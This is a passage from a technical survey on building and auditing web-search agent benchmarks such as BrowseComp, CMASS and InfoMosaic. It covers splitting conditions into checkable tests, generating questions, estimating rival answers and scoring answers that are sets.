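The auditor also labels each hop as required or confirmatory. A hop is required if removing it would leave the answer ambiguous or underdetermined, and confirmatory if it supports a condition without narrowing the answer. In the 80 BrowseComp questions that Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues kept, 70.4% of the hops are required. The researchers demand evidence for confirmatory hops too, since a question that states something false about its answer is faulty even if the false statement rules out no other candidates.

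A builder can use the same removal test after splitting a condition. Without the condition that both articles appeared in the same magazine, far more articles would fit the magazine question, so that condition is required and needs its own evidence. The labels can mislead when several conditions are removed, because each label is based on removing one condition at a time. Suppose Varnholm were the only lighthouse that ever burned and also the only one whose keeper entered parliament. Either fact would still identify it if the other were removed, so both would count as confirmatory. Removing both could leave dozens of candidates, so a builder who deletes every confirmatory condition at once can't assume that the answer is still unique.

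Another remedy is to test the link itself. For the book question, the builder would add a third test, that the person who wrote the book is the person who returned to acting. Suitable evidence would be a biography that mentions both the book and the acting career, or two sources that give the same date of birth and other details. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues have a general rule that matching names don't establish identity, and that all the hops behind an answer must agree on which person or thing they concern, as well as on edition, date, unit and scope.

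A search for matching words can't replace this test. In an invented example, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues look for documents showing that the Lumen Observatory was founded in 1987. Their filter selects any document that contains the observatory's name, "founded" or "established", and "1987". It would also select a page saying that the observatory is older and that its visitor centre was founded in 1987. They use the filter only to choose documents for a judge, who decides whether the words express the right relation.

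When several tests concern the same thing, the builder can also name it in each one. *VeriWeb* tells its reviewers to replace phrases such as "the country" in a subtask with the country's name. In one task, the agent must find the bank in Hong Kong whose net interest margin (a measure of what it earns from lending) rose most from 2022 to 2023. A later subtask asks for the chairman of "the bank(Hang Seng Bank)". Anyone can attempt or mark that subtask without having done the earlier ones, which is what *VeriWeb* means by calling each subtask a valid starting point.

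Replacing the name with a general noun has the opposite effect. Chen and colleagues had a language model break questions into self-contained searches, without expressions like "this person" or "the movie". Their example describes a fictional character who had a TV show that aired between the 1960s and 1980s and ran to fewer than 50 episodes. Two of the resulting searches are for TV shows that aired in those decades and for TV shows with fewer than 50 episodes. Each makes sense alone, but together they no longer require one show to meet both conditions, or the character to have appeared in it. They used the searches to collect misleading documents for the corpus, so pages about the wrong show suited their purpose, but the same sentences would be nearly useless as tests of an answer.

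Naming the thing has a cost as well. An agent that starts with "Hang Seng Bank" doesn't have to find the bank, so its result shows nothing about whether it could. The builder still needs a test for that step. *VeriWeb* reports results for the first subtask alone, for the whole task, and for the whole task when the agent receives the first subtask's answer:

| Model with a search engine | First subtask alone | Whole task | Whole task, first answer supplied |
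|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 23.2% | 9.9% | 15.6% |
| o3 | 18.2% | 6.0% | 10.6% |

Supplying the answer to the first step raises both success rates by more than half, so that step is evidently an obstacle. But GPT-5 still fails 84% of the tasks with that help, so most of its failures can't come from the first step alone.

These figures also suggest that subtasks with separate evidence can still have closely connected results. If success on the first subtask were statistically independent of success on the rest, GPT-5 should complete about 3.6% of whole tasks (23.2% of 15.6%), but it completes 9.9%. The same calculation gives too low a figure for all eight set-ups that the builders tested this way. This is probably partly because some tasks are easier than others at every step. An agent may also finish a task without completing the first subtask, for instance by finding the one bank it needs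 without compiling the full list.

### A procedure for one compound condition

The comment condition in the YouTube item reads "A top comment with over 1,000 likes mentions both 'Earthquake' and 'Baby scene'". It is a good example to work through because it has no stored value and several requirements, all of which apply to the same comment, which the question doesn't name.

1. **List the requirements that could be true or false separately.** There are four. The comment must be a top comment, have over 1,000 likes, mention "Earthquake" and mention "Baby scene".

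2. **Remove what is redundant and define what is vague.** None of the four implies another, but the wording leaves open how far down the page a "top" comment can be. The builder could specify the first ten comments on a stated date. It is simpler to delete "top" from the question, since the number of likes already shows that the comment is popular. Three requirements remain.

3. **Ask what each requirement is about.** All three are about a comment, and a video can have thousands. To see whether they can stand alone, the builder can try to invent a video that passes three separate tests and fails the condition. It takes only a moment: one comment with 1,500 likes mentions the earthquake, and another mentions the baby scene. Here Du and colleagues did better by leaving the condition whole than they would have done by following their own rule.

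4. **Store the shared thing and tie every test to it.** The builder records the comment's author, full text and number of likes, with the date of the check. The judge then applies all the tests to whichever comment the agent reports. That needn't be the stored one, because the condition requires only that some comment on the video qualifies. If the agent reports no comment, the judge has nothing to test and records that separately.

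5. **Give a requirement its own verdict if a separate failure would be informative.** The number of likes changes from day to day, while the text usually stays the same, so these deserve separate tests. The two phrases don't. An agent finds both by reading the same short text, and a program can look for both at once.

6. **Compare the tests with the original condition.** Any video with a comment that passes both tests should meet the condition, and any video that meets the condition should have such a comment. The two-comment video from the third step now fails, as it should.

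The four requirements have become two tests of a single comment: it has over 1,000 likes, and its text contains both phrases.

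## Building questions from verified evidence

The YouTube condition already existed, so the only problem was how to test it. A benchmark builder also has to produce hundreds of conditions. Each must be true of its question's answer, and the conditions in a question must together rule out every other answer. A writer can choose an answer and add conditions until nothing else seems to fit, or a person or program can gather facts first and write a question from them.

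### Starting from a known answer

OpenAI's question writers started each BrowseComp question from its answer. As Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof explain in *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), a writer chose a person, place or thing and then picked properties that would together identify it. One question asks for a short-lived 1990s television series that starred an actor born in Tennessee, an actor who had immigrated from the Caribbean, and an actor whose father was a law enforcement officer for more than three decades. A writer who knows the series can collect these facts from its cast list, but an agent has no obvious place to start. Most of the conditions are easy to check, though "short-lived" has no threshold.

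The writers then made three checks, summarised in *LAKEQA* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They ran up to five simple searches to make sure that none revealed the answer. They confirmed that the best models of the time failed. They also added criteria to any question that another person could answer within ten minutes.

All three checks measure difficulty. A question with two right answers can pass them more easily than a question with one, because a model is marked wrong if it gives the right answer that the question's writer didn't record.

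Adding criteria is also an odd way to make a question harder, since every condition is a clue. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FORT-Searcher*, a method for generating training questions, give a formula that makes this precise. They call a subset *P* of a question's conditions identifying if only the gold answer meets all the conditions in *P*. Let *Q*(*P*) be the smallest number of searches that can show that the gold answer meets them. An agent that relies only on evidence, and not on memory, then needs at least

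min *Q*(*P*), taken over all identifying subsets *P*,

searches. An extra condition leaves every existing identifying subset in place and may create new ones, so this minimum can fall but can't rise. If one search is enough to establish an identifying condition, the minimum is one, however many other conditions the question has. An agent that checks everything will have more to do when there are more conditions, but one that stops at the first sufficient clue won't. To make the question harder for that agent, the writer has to remove or reword the clue.

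Human writers also tend to choose things they have heard of. *LoHoSearch* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) found that far more Wikipedia pages link to the things BrowseComp questions describe without naming than to those in its own automatically built questions. Well-known things are easier to guess. The paper attributes the rise in top BrowseComp scores, from 30% to over 90% in about ten months, to human authorship. Human authorship may have limited how hard the questions were, but the questions didn't change in those months, so the rise must come from better agents or leaked answers.

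A writer can catch some of these problems by hand with the checklist in *Teaching AI Through Benchmark Construction* (2026), which describes a course built around writing benchmark questions. Writers search for combinations of the question's terms to see whether a page already contains the solution. They replace unique identifiers, such as a book's ISBN or an exact date paired with a name, with several non-unique properties. For a chain, they try only the opening and closing conditions to see whether an agent could skip the steps in between.

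### Starting from the evidence

Wang and colleagues build their own questions forwards, so the annotator doesn't need an answer in mind at the start. The annotator picks a document from a collection of about 40 million, turns a fact in it into a sub-question, and then looks for another document that can supply a sub-question depending on the first answer. One chain begins with the neighbourhoods that border Clinton Hill in Brooklyn, continues to their elementary schools, narrows these to the schools whose classes averaged at most ten pupils from 2008 to 2011, and ends with the one that had the fewest violent incidents. The 1,007 tasks use about 13 documents each, and at least four annotators review every task.

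Du and colleagues give this work to a program, InfoMosaic-Flow. They argue that no single writer knows enough about medicine, finance and maps, and that few people would make dozens of tool calls for every question. At each stage, one language model plans and another carries out its instructions:

1. **Scenario.** The planner receives a seed, such as an encyclopedia article or a clinical trial record, and proposes situations that a question could be about.
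2. **Tool calls.** The planner sends an instruction and the name of a domain, such as finance, to the executor. The executor chooses among that domain's tools, makes the calls and returns a summary of the evidence. The planner uses this to write its next instruction.
3. **Integration.** The planner combines the findings into a draft question with several conditions and an answer.
4. **Decomposition.** Another planner, the refiner, breaks the draft into separate conditions.
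5. **Attack.** A verifier that has only web search tries to find the answer from each condition alone.
6. **Rewriting.** The refiner changes any condition that gives the answer away.

The refiner repeats the last three steps until no single condition determines the answer and the verifier can't solve the whole question by web search. Automatic filters then discard items that took too few tool calls to build, items whose answers don't follow exactly from the recorded tool outputs, and items with contradictory or unnatural conditions. Finally, people review a sample and correct or discard the faulty items.

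The main advantage of this order is that the planner has the value before it writes the condition. For the Austin company, the executor could get both profit figures from an income-statement tool, and the planner could then write a condition around them. That would explain why the item stores figures as exact as $78,628,000.

The stopping criteria are weaker than they sound, because both depend on one agent's failure. GPT-5 with only web search later answered 38.2% of the finished items, although the loop was supposed to remove questions that web search could solve. The verifier may have failed some attempts by chance, or later human edits may have made some questions easier.

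A condition can also suggest the answer without determining it. Kone and Neste are headquartered in Espoo too, but anyone asked for a technology company from Espoo would probably try Nokia first. Neither criterion covers pairs of conditions or the possibility that another company fits the whole question.

### Testing InfoMosaic-Flow

Du and colleagues removed parts of the program to see what each contributed. Removing the executor reduced the average number of tool calls used to build a question from 59.1 to 7.8, and the average number of different tools from 43.1 to 5.6. Finance, the largest domain, has only 29 tools, so this comparison presumably used questions that span several domains.

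The executor makes the program explore more, but these counts from building the questions don't measure how hard the questions are to answer. An agent taking the benchmark is limited to 20 calls, and many of the builder's 59 calls probably retrieved facts that were not used in the question.

The test of rewriting is more direct, because it measures how often a solver gets the answers right:

| How the conditions were rewritten | Solver's accuracy |
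|---|---|
| Not at all | 45.1% |
| By GPT-5 without web search | 41.7% or 39.7% |
| By GPT-5 with repeated web searches | 31.3% |

Du and colleagues report the accuracy after rewriting without search as 41.7% in a table and 39.7% in their text, a drop of about 3 or 5 points. Either way, rewriting with search lowered accuracy much more, by 14 points. A model evidently can't tell which conditions are too revealing just by reading them, and has to search with them to find out.

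They interpret the lower accuracy as resistance to shortcuts. That is probably part of the explanation, but accuracy also falls when rewriting makes a question ambiguous, because a solver may then give a reasonable answer that doesn't match the stored one. The experiment can't separate the two effects. Separating them would require checking the answers marked wrong against the rewritten conditions.

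The human study didn't test whether a judge could decide each condition separately either. Three graduate students trained in language processing rated 120 randomly chosen problems on factual alignment, coherence and difficulty, before and after the quality checks. Scores were already high before the checks. Factual alignment improved most, because the checks corrected answers that didn't match their evidence. The raters agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement. But a coherent and difficult question with a condition like "minimal revenue" could still score well on all three ratings.

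### Hiding the answer without blurring the condition

Rewriting can hide an answer in two ways that have very different effects on checkability. It can widen a condition, so that more values are permitted but the limits remain clear, or it can blur the condition, so that nobody knows where the limits are. The revenue of the Austin company shows the difference:

| Wording | Does a search for it lead to the company? | Does a company with revenue of $82 million pass? |
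|---|---|---|
| Revenue of $78,628,000 in the quarter ending 30 June 2025 | Probably, since its accounts contain the figure | No |
| Revenue of $70 million to $80 million in the quarter ending 30 June 2025 | Probably not | No |
| Modest revenue in a mid-2025 quarter | Probably not | Nobody can tell |

The benchmark uses the middle version, which gives revenue as a range. A company's accounts state a single figure, so a keyword search for the range has little to match, but a judge with the accounts can immediately check whether the figure falls within it. Replacing the range with "modest revenue" would hide little more and make the test useless.

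InfoMosaic-Flow's loop has no safeguard against this second rewrite. The verifier shows only whether it can find the answer, and a blurred condition is hard to search for, so blurring helps a question meet both stopping criteria. As a third criterion, a builder could require each condition to pass a review by people who don't know the gold answer.

*Search More, Think Less* (2026) lists rewriting strategies that include both kinds of change, and it also prohibits subjective or vague phrasing. One example changes "won the Nobel Prize twice" to "won the Nobel Prize more than once", which is broader but just as exact. Another changes "founded in 1949" to "founded in the late 1940s", which clearly includes 1949 but only arguably includes 1945. "Founded between 1945 and 1949" would hide the year just as well without that ambiguity.

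Even a change that seems harmless can remove information a judge needs. One of the data files behind the Brooklyn question has "vadir" in its name, short for Violent and Disruptive Incident Reporting. Wang and colleagues have their annotators write "violent incidents in New York City public schools" instead, so that an agent can't search for the file's name. The new wording reads better but no longer identifies the source, and police records might give a different count.

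Deng and colleagues show that a builder can often close a shortcut without blurring anything. They look for four kinds:

- One page supports several conditions at once.
- One condition fits only the answer or a handful of other things.
- The question contains an exact name, number or phrase that an agent can type into a search engine.
- The model recognises the answer from memory.

They address the first problem by combining facts from separate records. If two records show that two artists each performed at a certain venue, the question can say that they performed at the same venue. Anyone can check this, even if no single page contains this fact. Similarly, a question can describe the Austin company as one whose loss in the second quarter of 2025 was larger than its profit in the first.

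They also replace exact values with broader ones, such as 1863 with "the second half of the nineteenth century". Then they have a strong search agent attempt each draft. If the agent finds the answer too easily, they make the clues less revealing. If it can't find the answer at all, they narrow the clues again or restore missing ones.

In an audit of 150 questions, 94% of those that needed no repair had a unique answer and 92% had unambiguous wording. Among drafts that the agent had failed to solve, the figures were only 72% and 74%, and repair raised them to 90% and 88%. The agent also fails on questions that are clear but difficult, so the gap between the two groups doesn't measure vagueness alone. Still, more than a quarter of the drafts it failed to solve had no unique answer, so a builder who simply keeps whatever agents can't solve will collect many faulty questions.

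*SearchArt* (2026), another method for producing training questions, also warns that obscuring clues can leave an answer ambiguous or impossible to verify, and uses five stages of checking to remove such cases. *Bathys* (2026) uses one agent to measure difficulty and another to look for competing answers, and discards questions that still fail after a limited number of repairs. In *REDSearcher* (2026), a program searches for the text of the question and drops the question unless the answer appears in the extracts from the top 50 results. In BrowseComp's five-search check, the writer instead wants the answer not to appear. The two checks are compatible if the answer is on the web but hard to pick out among many other names. After REDSearcher's checks, over 85% of its questions passed human review, and annotators solved 47% of them within half an hour.

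Wu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox*, avoid the conflict by giving up meaningful conditions. They argue that any meaningful condition helps a search engine. Someone looking for a Jay Chou ballad from 2003 that lasts over four minutes and features a piano can type in all of that and get a short list. Their benchmark, VERITAS, instead uses a hash, a string of characters that a program computes from text. A hash is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and similar texts have unrelated hashes. One task is to find the AI model, among those Google has published on the site Hugging Face, whose name has a given hash.

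An agent can't search for such a condition, so it has to list the candidates and test them one by one. If one of *N* candidates fits, the agent tests (*N* + 1)/2 on average to find it, or about 100 for an archipelago with 200 lighthouses. A program can check any answer with certainty. But the condition applies to an exact string, so "Varnholm" and "Varnholm Lighthouse" would have different hashes. The method therefore suits catalogues with fixed names better than lighthouses. It also produces questions that nobody would ask for their own sake.

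### Graphs and set formulas

Some builders plan a question as a formula or a graph before putting it into words. A graph here is a network of things, such as people, places and albums, joined by the relations between them. The plan lets a program apply rules to the conditions before anyone writes a sentence, and three methods differ in how much those rules guarantee:

| Method | Rule for one condition | Rule for the whole set |
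|---|---|---|
| WebShaper (Tao and colleagues) | No named fact should attach directly to the answer | When a description replaces a name, the name must be the right type of thing |
| InfoSeek (Xia and colleagues) | The things that meet one condition must not all meet another | A model that reads the supporting pages must find exactly one answer |
| LoHoSearch (Zhao and colleagues) | More than three things in the graph must meet it | Exactly one thing in the graph may meet all of them |

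Tao and colleagues start with a simple question and replace the names in it with descriptions, layer by layer. They state that the answer always stays the same, but this holds only if each description fits the name it replaces and nothing else. If "born in London" becomes "born in a European capital where most people speak English", Alan Turing is still a right answer, but Dublin also fits the description, so a mathematician born there might now meet every condition. Replacing a name with a true description can add answers but never remove any. WebShaper's formula controls the question's structure but doesn't guarantee its facts. The program checks only that the name is the right type of thing, not that the description is true of it, so a false description could even make the gold answer wrong.

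Xia and colleagues' rule excludes any condition that identifies the answer by itself. Every condition they choose is true of the answer, so if one were true of the answer alone, everything that met it would also meet all the others, which the rule forbids. Du and colleagues use a web search to try to establish that no single condition identifies the answer. In practice, a program can only approximate Xia and colleagues' rule, because it rarely has a complete list of, say, everyone who studied at Cambridge.

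To check the whole set of conditions together, they give a model the supporting pages mixed with misleading ones and drop the question if the model finds no answer, a wrong answer or more than one answer. This check will miss another valid answer if its page isn't among those provided. The method cost $571.80 for 52,138 questions, or about a cent each.

LoHoSearch comes closest to proving that each question has only one answer. Zhao and colleagues built a graph of 7.62 million Wikipedia pages and 265 million links. For one type of question, a program picks an answer and three pages that the answer's page links to. The three links together must fit only the answer, and any two must also fit at least one other candidate of the same type, so every link is needed. The program then replaces the names of the linked pages with descriptions and checks whether any other page that fits a description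 would lead to a different answer. It appears to substitute one page at a time, so it could miss a second answer that emerges only when two pages are substituted together. For the other type of question, which involves up to ten interlinked things, the program searches the entire graph for any other set with the same types and links.

This guarantee applies to links between pages, but the finished question consists of sentences. A link from an album to a person may mean that the person wrote a song, produced it or only inspired it, and a language model has to describe the relationship without revealing the person's name. One resulting condition describes an album with a track by someone who shares a name with the winner of an award. The award has "an alternative name that includes an acronym for a community service initiative". Wikipedia also omits many things, and many links between the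 things it includes.

Human reviewers accepted 75.5% of the questions as written and another 22.3% after small changes to the wording. The program had found only one answer in the graph for every question, but the reviewers confirmed that the answer was unique for 70.8% of them. For the other 29.2%, they found no other answer but couldn't rule one out.

The question's wording can therefore undo what the graph established, so a builder has to repeat the checks after rewriting. *CocoonBench* (2026), a multilingual benchmark that also starts from graphs, requires rechecking that the answer is unique and every condition is necessary after any edit that changes a factual constraint. The rule also discourages blurring, because a program can search a database again for revenue between $70 million and $80 million, but it can't search for "modest revenue" until someone defines it.

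## Making sure that only one answer fits

A gold answer is unique only if every other candidate fails at least one condition. Sub-answers can't establish this, since Core Scientific's stored city, profit figures, beta and revenue would be the same even if a second Austin company met all the conditions.

Uniqueness also depends on what the question asks for. If it asks for an attribute *f*(*x*), such as a release year, then the acceptable answers are the values of *f*(*x*) for every *x* that meets the conditions, and the builder needs exactly one such value. If two films fit the clues and both came out in 2012, a question that asks only for the year still has one answer. A question that asks for an award can have five answers even when only one person fits the clues, if that person has won five awards.

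*Bathys* gives an example in which every clue is needed. The task is to find the release year of a film from three of its actors, who are described by their other roles. The actors are Tom Hardy, Gary Oldman and Michael Caine, and the film is *The Dark Knight Rises* (2012). No two of the actors are enough to determine the year, since Hardy and Caine were also in *Inception* (2010), and Oldman and Caine in *Batman Begins* (2005). The method is to find three or four links like these, where each pair fits at least two different answers but all of them together fit only one film.

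### How many rivals to expect

A builder who can't check every candidate can still estimate how many rivals to expect. Suppose there are *N* other candidates, and a share *p*₁ of them meets the first condition, *p*₂ the second, and so on. If the conditions are statistically independent, a randomly chosen candidate meets all of them with probability *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ*. The expected number of rivals is therefore

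λ = *N* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ*

Each candidate has a 1 − λ/*N* probability of not being a rival. If the candidates are also independent, the probability of having no rivals is (1 − λ/*N*)ᴺ, which is very close to *e*^(−λ) when *N* is much larger than λ.

Here is the calculation for a simplified version of the Austin item. All the rates are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

| Condition | Assumed share that meets it | Expected companies left |
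|---|---|---|
| Any other listed company | | 6,000 |
| Headquarters in Austin | 1% | 60 |
| Profit in the first quarter of 2025, loss in the second | 5% | 3 |
| Share price up 10% to 20% | 10% | 0.3 |

With λ = 0.3, the chance of no rival is about 74%, so roughly one in four questions built this way would have a second right answer. In a benchmark of 600, that is about 155 questions. To reduce the share to one in a hundred, the builder would have to lower λ to 0.01 by adding a condition that only one company in 30 meets. The real item has two more conditions, on beta and revenue, which may well be strict enough.

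### Conditions that go together

Multiplying the shares gives the wrong result when meeting one condition makes a candidate more likely to meet another. Each share should then be calculated only among candidates that already meet the earlier conditions. For example, if "in Finland" comes after "in Espoo", its share is 100%, because everything in Espoo is in Finland.

A BrowseComp question shows how large the error can be. It asks for an actor, given five date ranges and a number of children. The table applies two sets of assumed shares to 20,000 actors with published biographies.

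| Condition | Share of all actors | Share of actors who meet the conditions above |
|---|---|---|
| Born 1951–1959 | 10% | 10% |
| Father born 1921–1929 | 10% | 50% |
| Father married 1941–1949 | 10% | 40% |
| Actor married 1976–1984 | 10% | 40% |
| Went to a school founded 1941–1949 | 5% | 5% |
| Two children as of 2023 | 30% | 30% |
| **Expected rivals** | **0.03** | **2.4** |
| **Chance of no rival** | **97%** | **9%** |

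The family dates account for the whole difference. Someone born in the 1950s is quite likely to have a father born in the 1920s, who is quite likely to have married in the 1940s. The four clues therefore exclude far fewer people than four independent clues would.

The gold answer is the Indian actor Rishi Kapoor, but *Bathys* reports that the American actor Matthew Modine also fits every clue. The question doesn't specify what kind of school it means, and Modine attended the Stella Adler Studio of Acting, founded in 1949. Changing "a school" to "a secondary school" might exclude him. But if the right-hand column is roughly correct, other people probably fit too, so excluding him wouldn't make the answer unique.

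Even with the right λ, the formula for the chance of no rival can be wrong, because rivals often come in groups. Rishi Kapoor's brothers Randhir and Rajiv were also actors, and both clues about the father fit them too. Their birth years, 1947 and 1962, exclude them, but a slightly wider range would have included one or both. When candidates resemble each other, more questions have no rival than the formula predicts for a given λ, and the questions that do have rivals tend to have several. A builder should therefore look first at things that closely resemble the gold answer, which for Core Scientific means other bitcoin miners.

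### Evidence for and against a candidate

An estimate can show a builder how much to worry about rival answers, but the builder needs evidence about actual candidates before accepting a question. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues distinguish inclusion evidence, which shows that a candidate meets a condition, from exclusion evidence, which shows that a candidate fails one.

Confirming a rival takes inclusion evidence for every condition, but one piece of exclusion evidence is enough to dismiss it, so the order of checking affects how much work the builder has to do. With the assumed rates above, the builder could use a complete list of companies in Austin to exclude 5,940 candidates at once, look up share prices for the remaining 60, and read the accounts of the six or so still left. Starting with the accounts would mean reading those of all 6,000 companies.

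A failed search doesn't establish whether a candidate fits the question. Suppose an agent looks for a keeper of another lighthouse, Skarholm, who sat in parliament, and finds nothing. There may have been no such keeper, or the right page may spell the keeper's name differently, rank just below the results the agent read, or be missing from the corpus. If the builder counted every failed search as an exclusion, poorly documented lighthouses would be ruled out, and the question would seem to have a unique answer only because the records are incomplete. Counting failed searches as inclusions would be just as bad, because almost every question would then seem to have more than one answer.

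This is why Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues let an unresolved candidate block a question. Likewise, if they know from elsewhere that something belongs in an answer, they can't leave it out just because none of the 553 million documents in their corpus mentions it.

Exclusion is a large part of the work. In the questions that ask for a set or a total, about 35% of the reasoning steps that Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues kept exclude something. Across all 423 questions, nearly a fifth of the 40,736 document judgments concern documents that support only exclusions. If a benchmark stores evidence only for its gold answers, nobody can later check whether anyone did this work.

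### Agents that look for rivals

CMASS splits the search for other answers that could also fit among several agents. An auditor goes first, looking for pages that list many candidates, searching for known candidates by name, and searching with descriptions of the category. It inspects the top 50 results of each query.

If the question passes, another agent, the hunter, looks for rival answers, missing or wrongly included members of a set, conflicting values and other ways to read the question. It may use the live web to find leads, but its evidence must come from the corpus. When the answer is a total, or when someone has changed the stored answer, two hunters are used. One looks through pages that list candidates, and the other searches for candidates by name.

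A third agent, the verifier, reads the passages that the hunter cites and decides whether they undermine the answer. This check is sensible because an agent told to find a rival will probably report weak ones too. If the verifier confirms the problem, the question gets one more repair. A second confirmed problem removes it from the benchmark. One of the researchers then reviews the remaining questions, including the decision on each candidate.

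Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues found that these agents sometimes left out conditions, accepted partial matches or overlooked alternatives. Running the agents again can change which questions pass, even though the corpus stays the same.

In *Bathys*, the agent that checks uniqueness tries to solve the question and looks for competing answers before it sees the stored answer or the evidence for it. Hiding the gold answer from human reviewers guards against the same bias. *Bathys* states that the agent's verdict covers only the candidates it inspected.

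### What agreement between solvers shows

Searching for rival answers takes a lot of work, so some builders have agents attempt the question several times and treat agreement as a sign that the answer is unique. In *QuarkMedSearch*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) used this method on tens of thousands of Chinese medical questions for training search agents, too many for people to check. They kept a question only if one model reached the stored answer in every run and several other models reached it too. They retested questions that failed because of a search or parsing error and discarded the other failures.

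Agreement between runs is weak evidence that a question has only one right answer, because a solver normally stops at the first answer that fits. To take invented but plausible figures, suppose a question has two right answers, and a solver returns the better-known one, which is also the stored one, in 90% of its runs. Three independent runs will all return it 73% of the time, so the filter will usually keep this faulty question. If a hard question has only one right answer and the solver finds it in 60% of its runs, all three runs will succeed only 22% of the time, so the filter will usually discard a good question.

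Using several models as solvers helps if one of them has an odd gap in its knowledge, but it helps less if they all use the same search engine and read the same misleading page, or all learned the same popular error in training. If the stored answer also came from that page, every solver will agree with it even though it is wrong.

Disagreement is just as hard to interpret, because the question may be faulty or merely difficult. Lin and colleagues also built a benchmark of 140 questions and had medical experts check each one for clarity, difficulty and a single correct answer. The best model they tested, GLM-5, averaged 58.6% over three attempts per question. It can't have solved more than 58.6% of the questions on all three attempts, so keeping only the questions it solved every time would have removed at least 41% of a set that experts had approved.

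*SearchArt* applies a similar filter to questions modelled on real users' requests, dropping any whose answers differ between attempts. One of its example questions is whether to replace two 27-inch monitors with a single 32-inch one. Two sensible advisers could disagree without either being wrong, so the filter will tend to remove requests that call for judgment.

The differing answers are worth keeping, though, because some agent found each one plausible. A builder can check each one against the conditions, which takes much less work than searching for other possible answers from scratch.

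### Rivals that audits have found

Zhao and colleagues, who developed FINEVERIFY, used differing answers to audit 200 BrowseComp-Plus questions. They sampled several answers to each question and tested every answer against every condition. They flagged a question if two or more different answers passed all the tests, or if the gold answer failed one. Two of the researchers then examined each flagged question separately and counted it as an error only if both agreed.

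Of the ten errors they confirmed, four were mistakes in the question, such as a clue that was false of the gold answer. The other six questions had more than one acceptable answer:

| What the question asks for | Stored answer | Also acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| An esports player's former team | Jin Air Green Wings | Ever8 Winners; Seoul |
| A book about an addictive substance made from a flower | *In the Arms of Morpheus* | *Opium: A Portrait of the Heavenly Demon* |
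| An author of papers on edible mushrooms | Jacek Rojowski | Bożena Muszyńska |
| An explorer's first name | Sadiq | Muhammad; M. |
| A pastor's name | Eno Ebele Jerry | Eno Ebele Eze; Eno Ene-Obong |
| The name of a field | Peaceful Valley | Peaceful Valley Gardens |

Only the first three have true rivals. In the last three, the answers are different names for the same person or place, so the builder needs a list of accepted names but doesn't have to change the question. The audit found true rivals in 3 of the 200 questions, or 1.5%. The real rate is probably higher, because the audit could test only answers that a model had proposed.

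The review in *Bathys* found a similar mixture among eight BrowseComp entries whose stored answers caused trouble during marking. Modine is the only separate rival answer among them. The others involve misspellings, such as "Masata Kato" for Masato Kato, and fuller or alternative names. These cases came up by chance during an evaluation of 1,266 questions, so they are weak evidence of how many rivals a deliberate search would find.

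The three rival answers that do fit arose in two ways. In the mushroom question, two authors fit all six clues. Five of the clues each describe what a paper by the author says. Such a clue also fits every co-author of that paper, so the five together can rule out surprisingly few people.

In the other two questions, the clues identify the right person, but the attribute requested has several values. One is the esports question. The other identifies Barbara Hodgson through the sale of her collection, but two of her books fit the description. This kind of rival is the easiest to find, because the builder doesn't have to search among other candidates. The builder only has to list everything the gold person has won, written or belonged to and count the entries that answer the question.

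### Narrowing the question or widening the answer

One HotpotQA question in CMASS has the same fault. It asks which award went to the physicist who identified the Rabi cycle. The stored answer is the Nobel Prize, but that physicist, Isidor Rabi, won several awards. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues repaired the question by asking for an award he won after 1942 but before 1948, which leaves only the Nobel Prize.

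They also repaired a question that asks for a set of basketball players who entered the NBA draft between 2015 and 2024, were born in the first week of August and averaged over 15 points per game "in a season". The stored answer lists three players but omits Sasha Vezenkov, who also qualifies because of a season in Europe's EuroLeague. Changing the wording to "in an NBA season" makes the three-player answer correct.

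Zhao and colleagues mostly did the opposite and added the rival to the list of accepted answers. This leaves the question unchanged but deals only with rivals that someone has already found. Adding a condition also reduces the expected number of undiscovered rivals, because it multiplies λ by another share. However, the condition may make the question easier to solve. It can also make the question less natural, since few people curious about Rabi would ask for an award he won between 1942 and 1948.

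### Accepting any right answer

A builder can also give up the requirement of a single answer. *BEYONDBENCH* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) generates logic and mathematics problems and uses a program to compute every solution to each one. Some problems have only one solution, but the puzzle of placing eight queens on a standard chessboard so that none attacks another has 92. The judge accepts any of the computed solutions.

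This works because the candidates form a finite list and a program can test each one with certainty. Few questions about the web meet both conditions, though a question about a fixed database can. If the only source is a table of 6,000 companies with their cities, profits and share prices, a single query returns every company that fits.

For other questions, a judge could check the agent's answer against the conditions. The judge would first compare it with the gold answer, and look up the evidence only if they differed. The builder would then not have to find every other valid answer in advance, since an agent that gave one would still get credit. Marking would take more work, and the conditions would have to be clear enough for the judge to apply to an unfamiliar answer, unlike "minimal revenue", which would leave the judge guessing.

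### Asking for all the answers

If several answers fit, the question can ask for all of them. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) contains 900 research tasks in 17 fields, and many of the tasks require a complete set of answers. One task is to list every country with one to two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%, according to World Bank data for 2023.

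That question is unusually easy to verify because it names its source and the list of countries is short enough to check in full. It also excludes countries without immunisation data for that year, so the builder doesn't have to guess what a missing figure means.

To check the stored sets, three reviewers researched each question without seeing the answer. When a reviewer's result differed from the stored answer, the organisers worked out whether the answer, the reviewer or the question was at fault, and dropped the ambiguous questions. This is also a form of solver agreement, but a disagreement leads to an investigation, so a hard question can stay in the benchmark.

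Gupta and colleagues score each reply by precision, the share of the agent's answers that are right, and recall, the share of the stored answers that the agent found. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the stored set has ten members and an agent returns nine of them plus one wrong answer, its precision, recall and F1 are all 90%. Under a strict rule that requires an exact match, it scores zero. In the benchmark's first results, Google's Gemini Deep Research agent had an average F1 of 81.9% but returned exactly the right set for only 66.1% of the questions. In 10.3% of cases, it returned every correct answer but also at least one wrong one.

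CMASS includes 71 questions from DeepSearchQA, and Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues report a strict and a relaxed score for them. Under the relaxed score, an incomplete set counts as correct if it has at least one member and no wrong ones.

| Model with search | Strict | Relaxed | Extra questions passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.1% | 93.0% | 2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38.0% | 53.5% | 11 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 39.4% | 53.5% | 10 |

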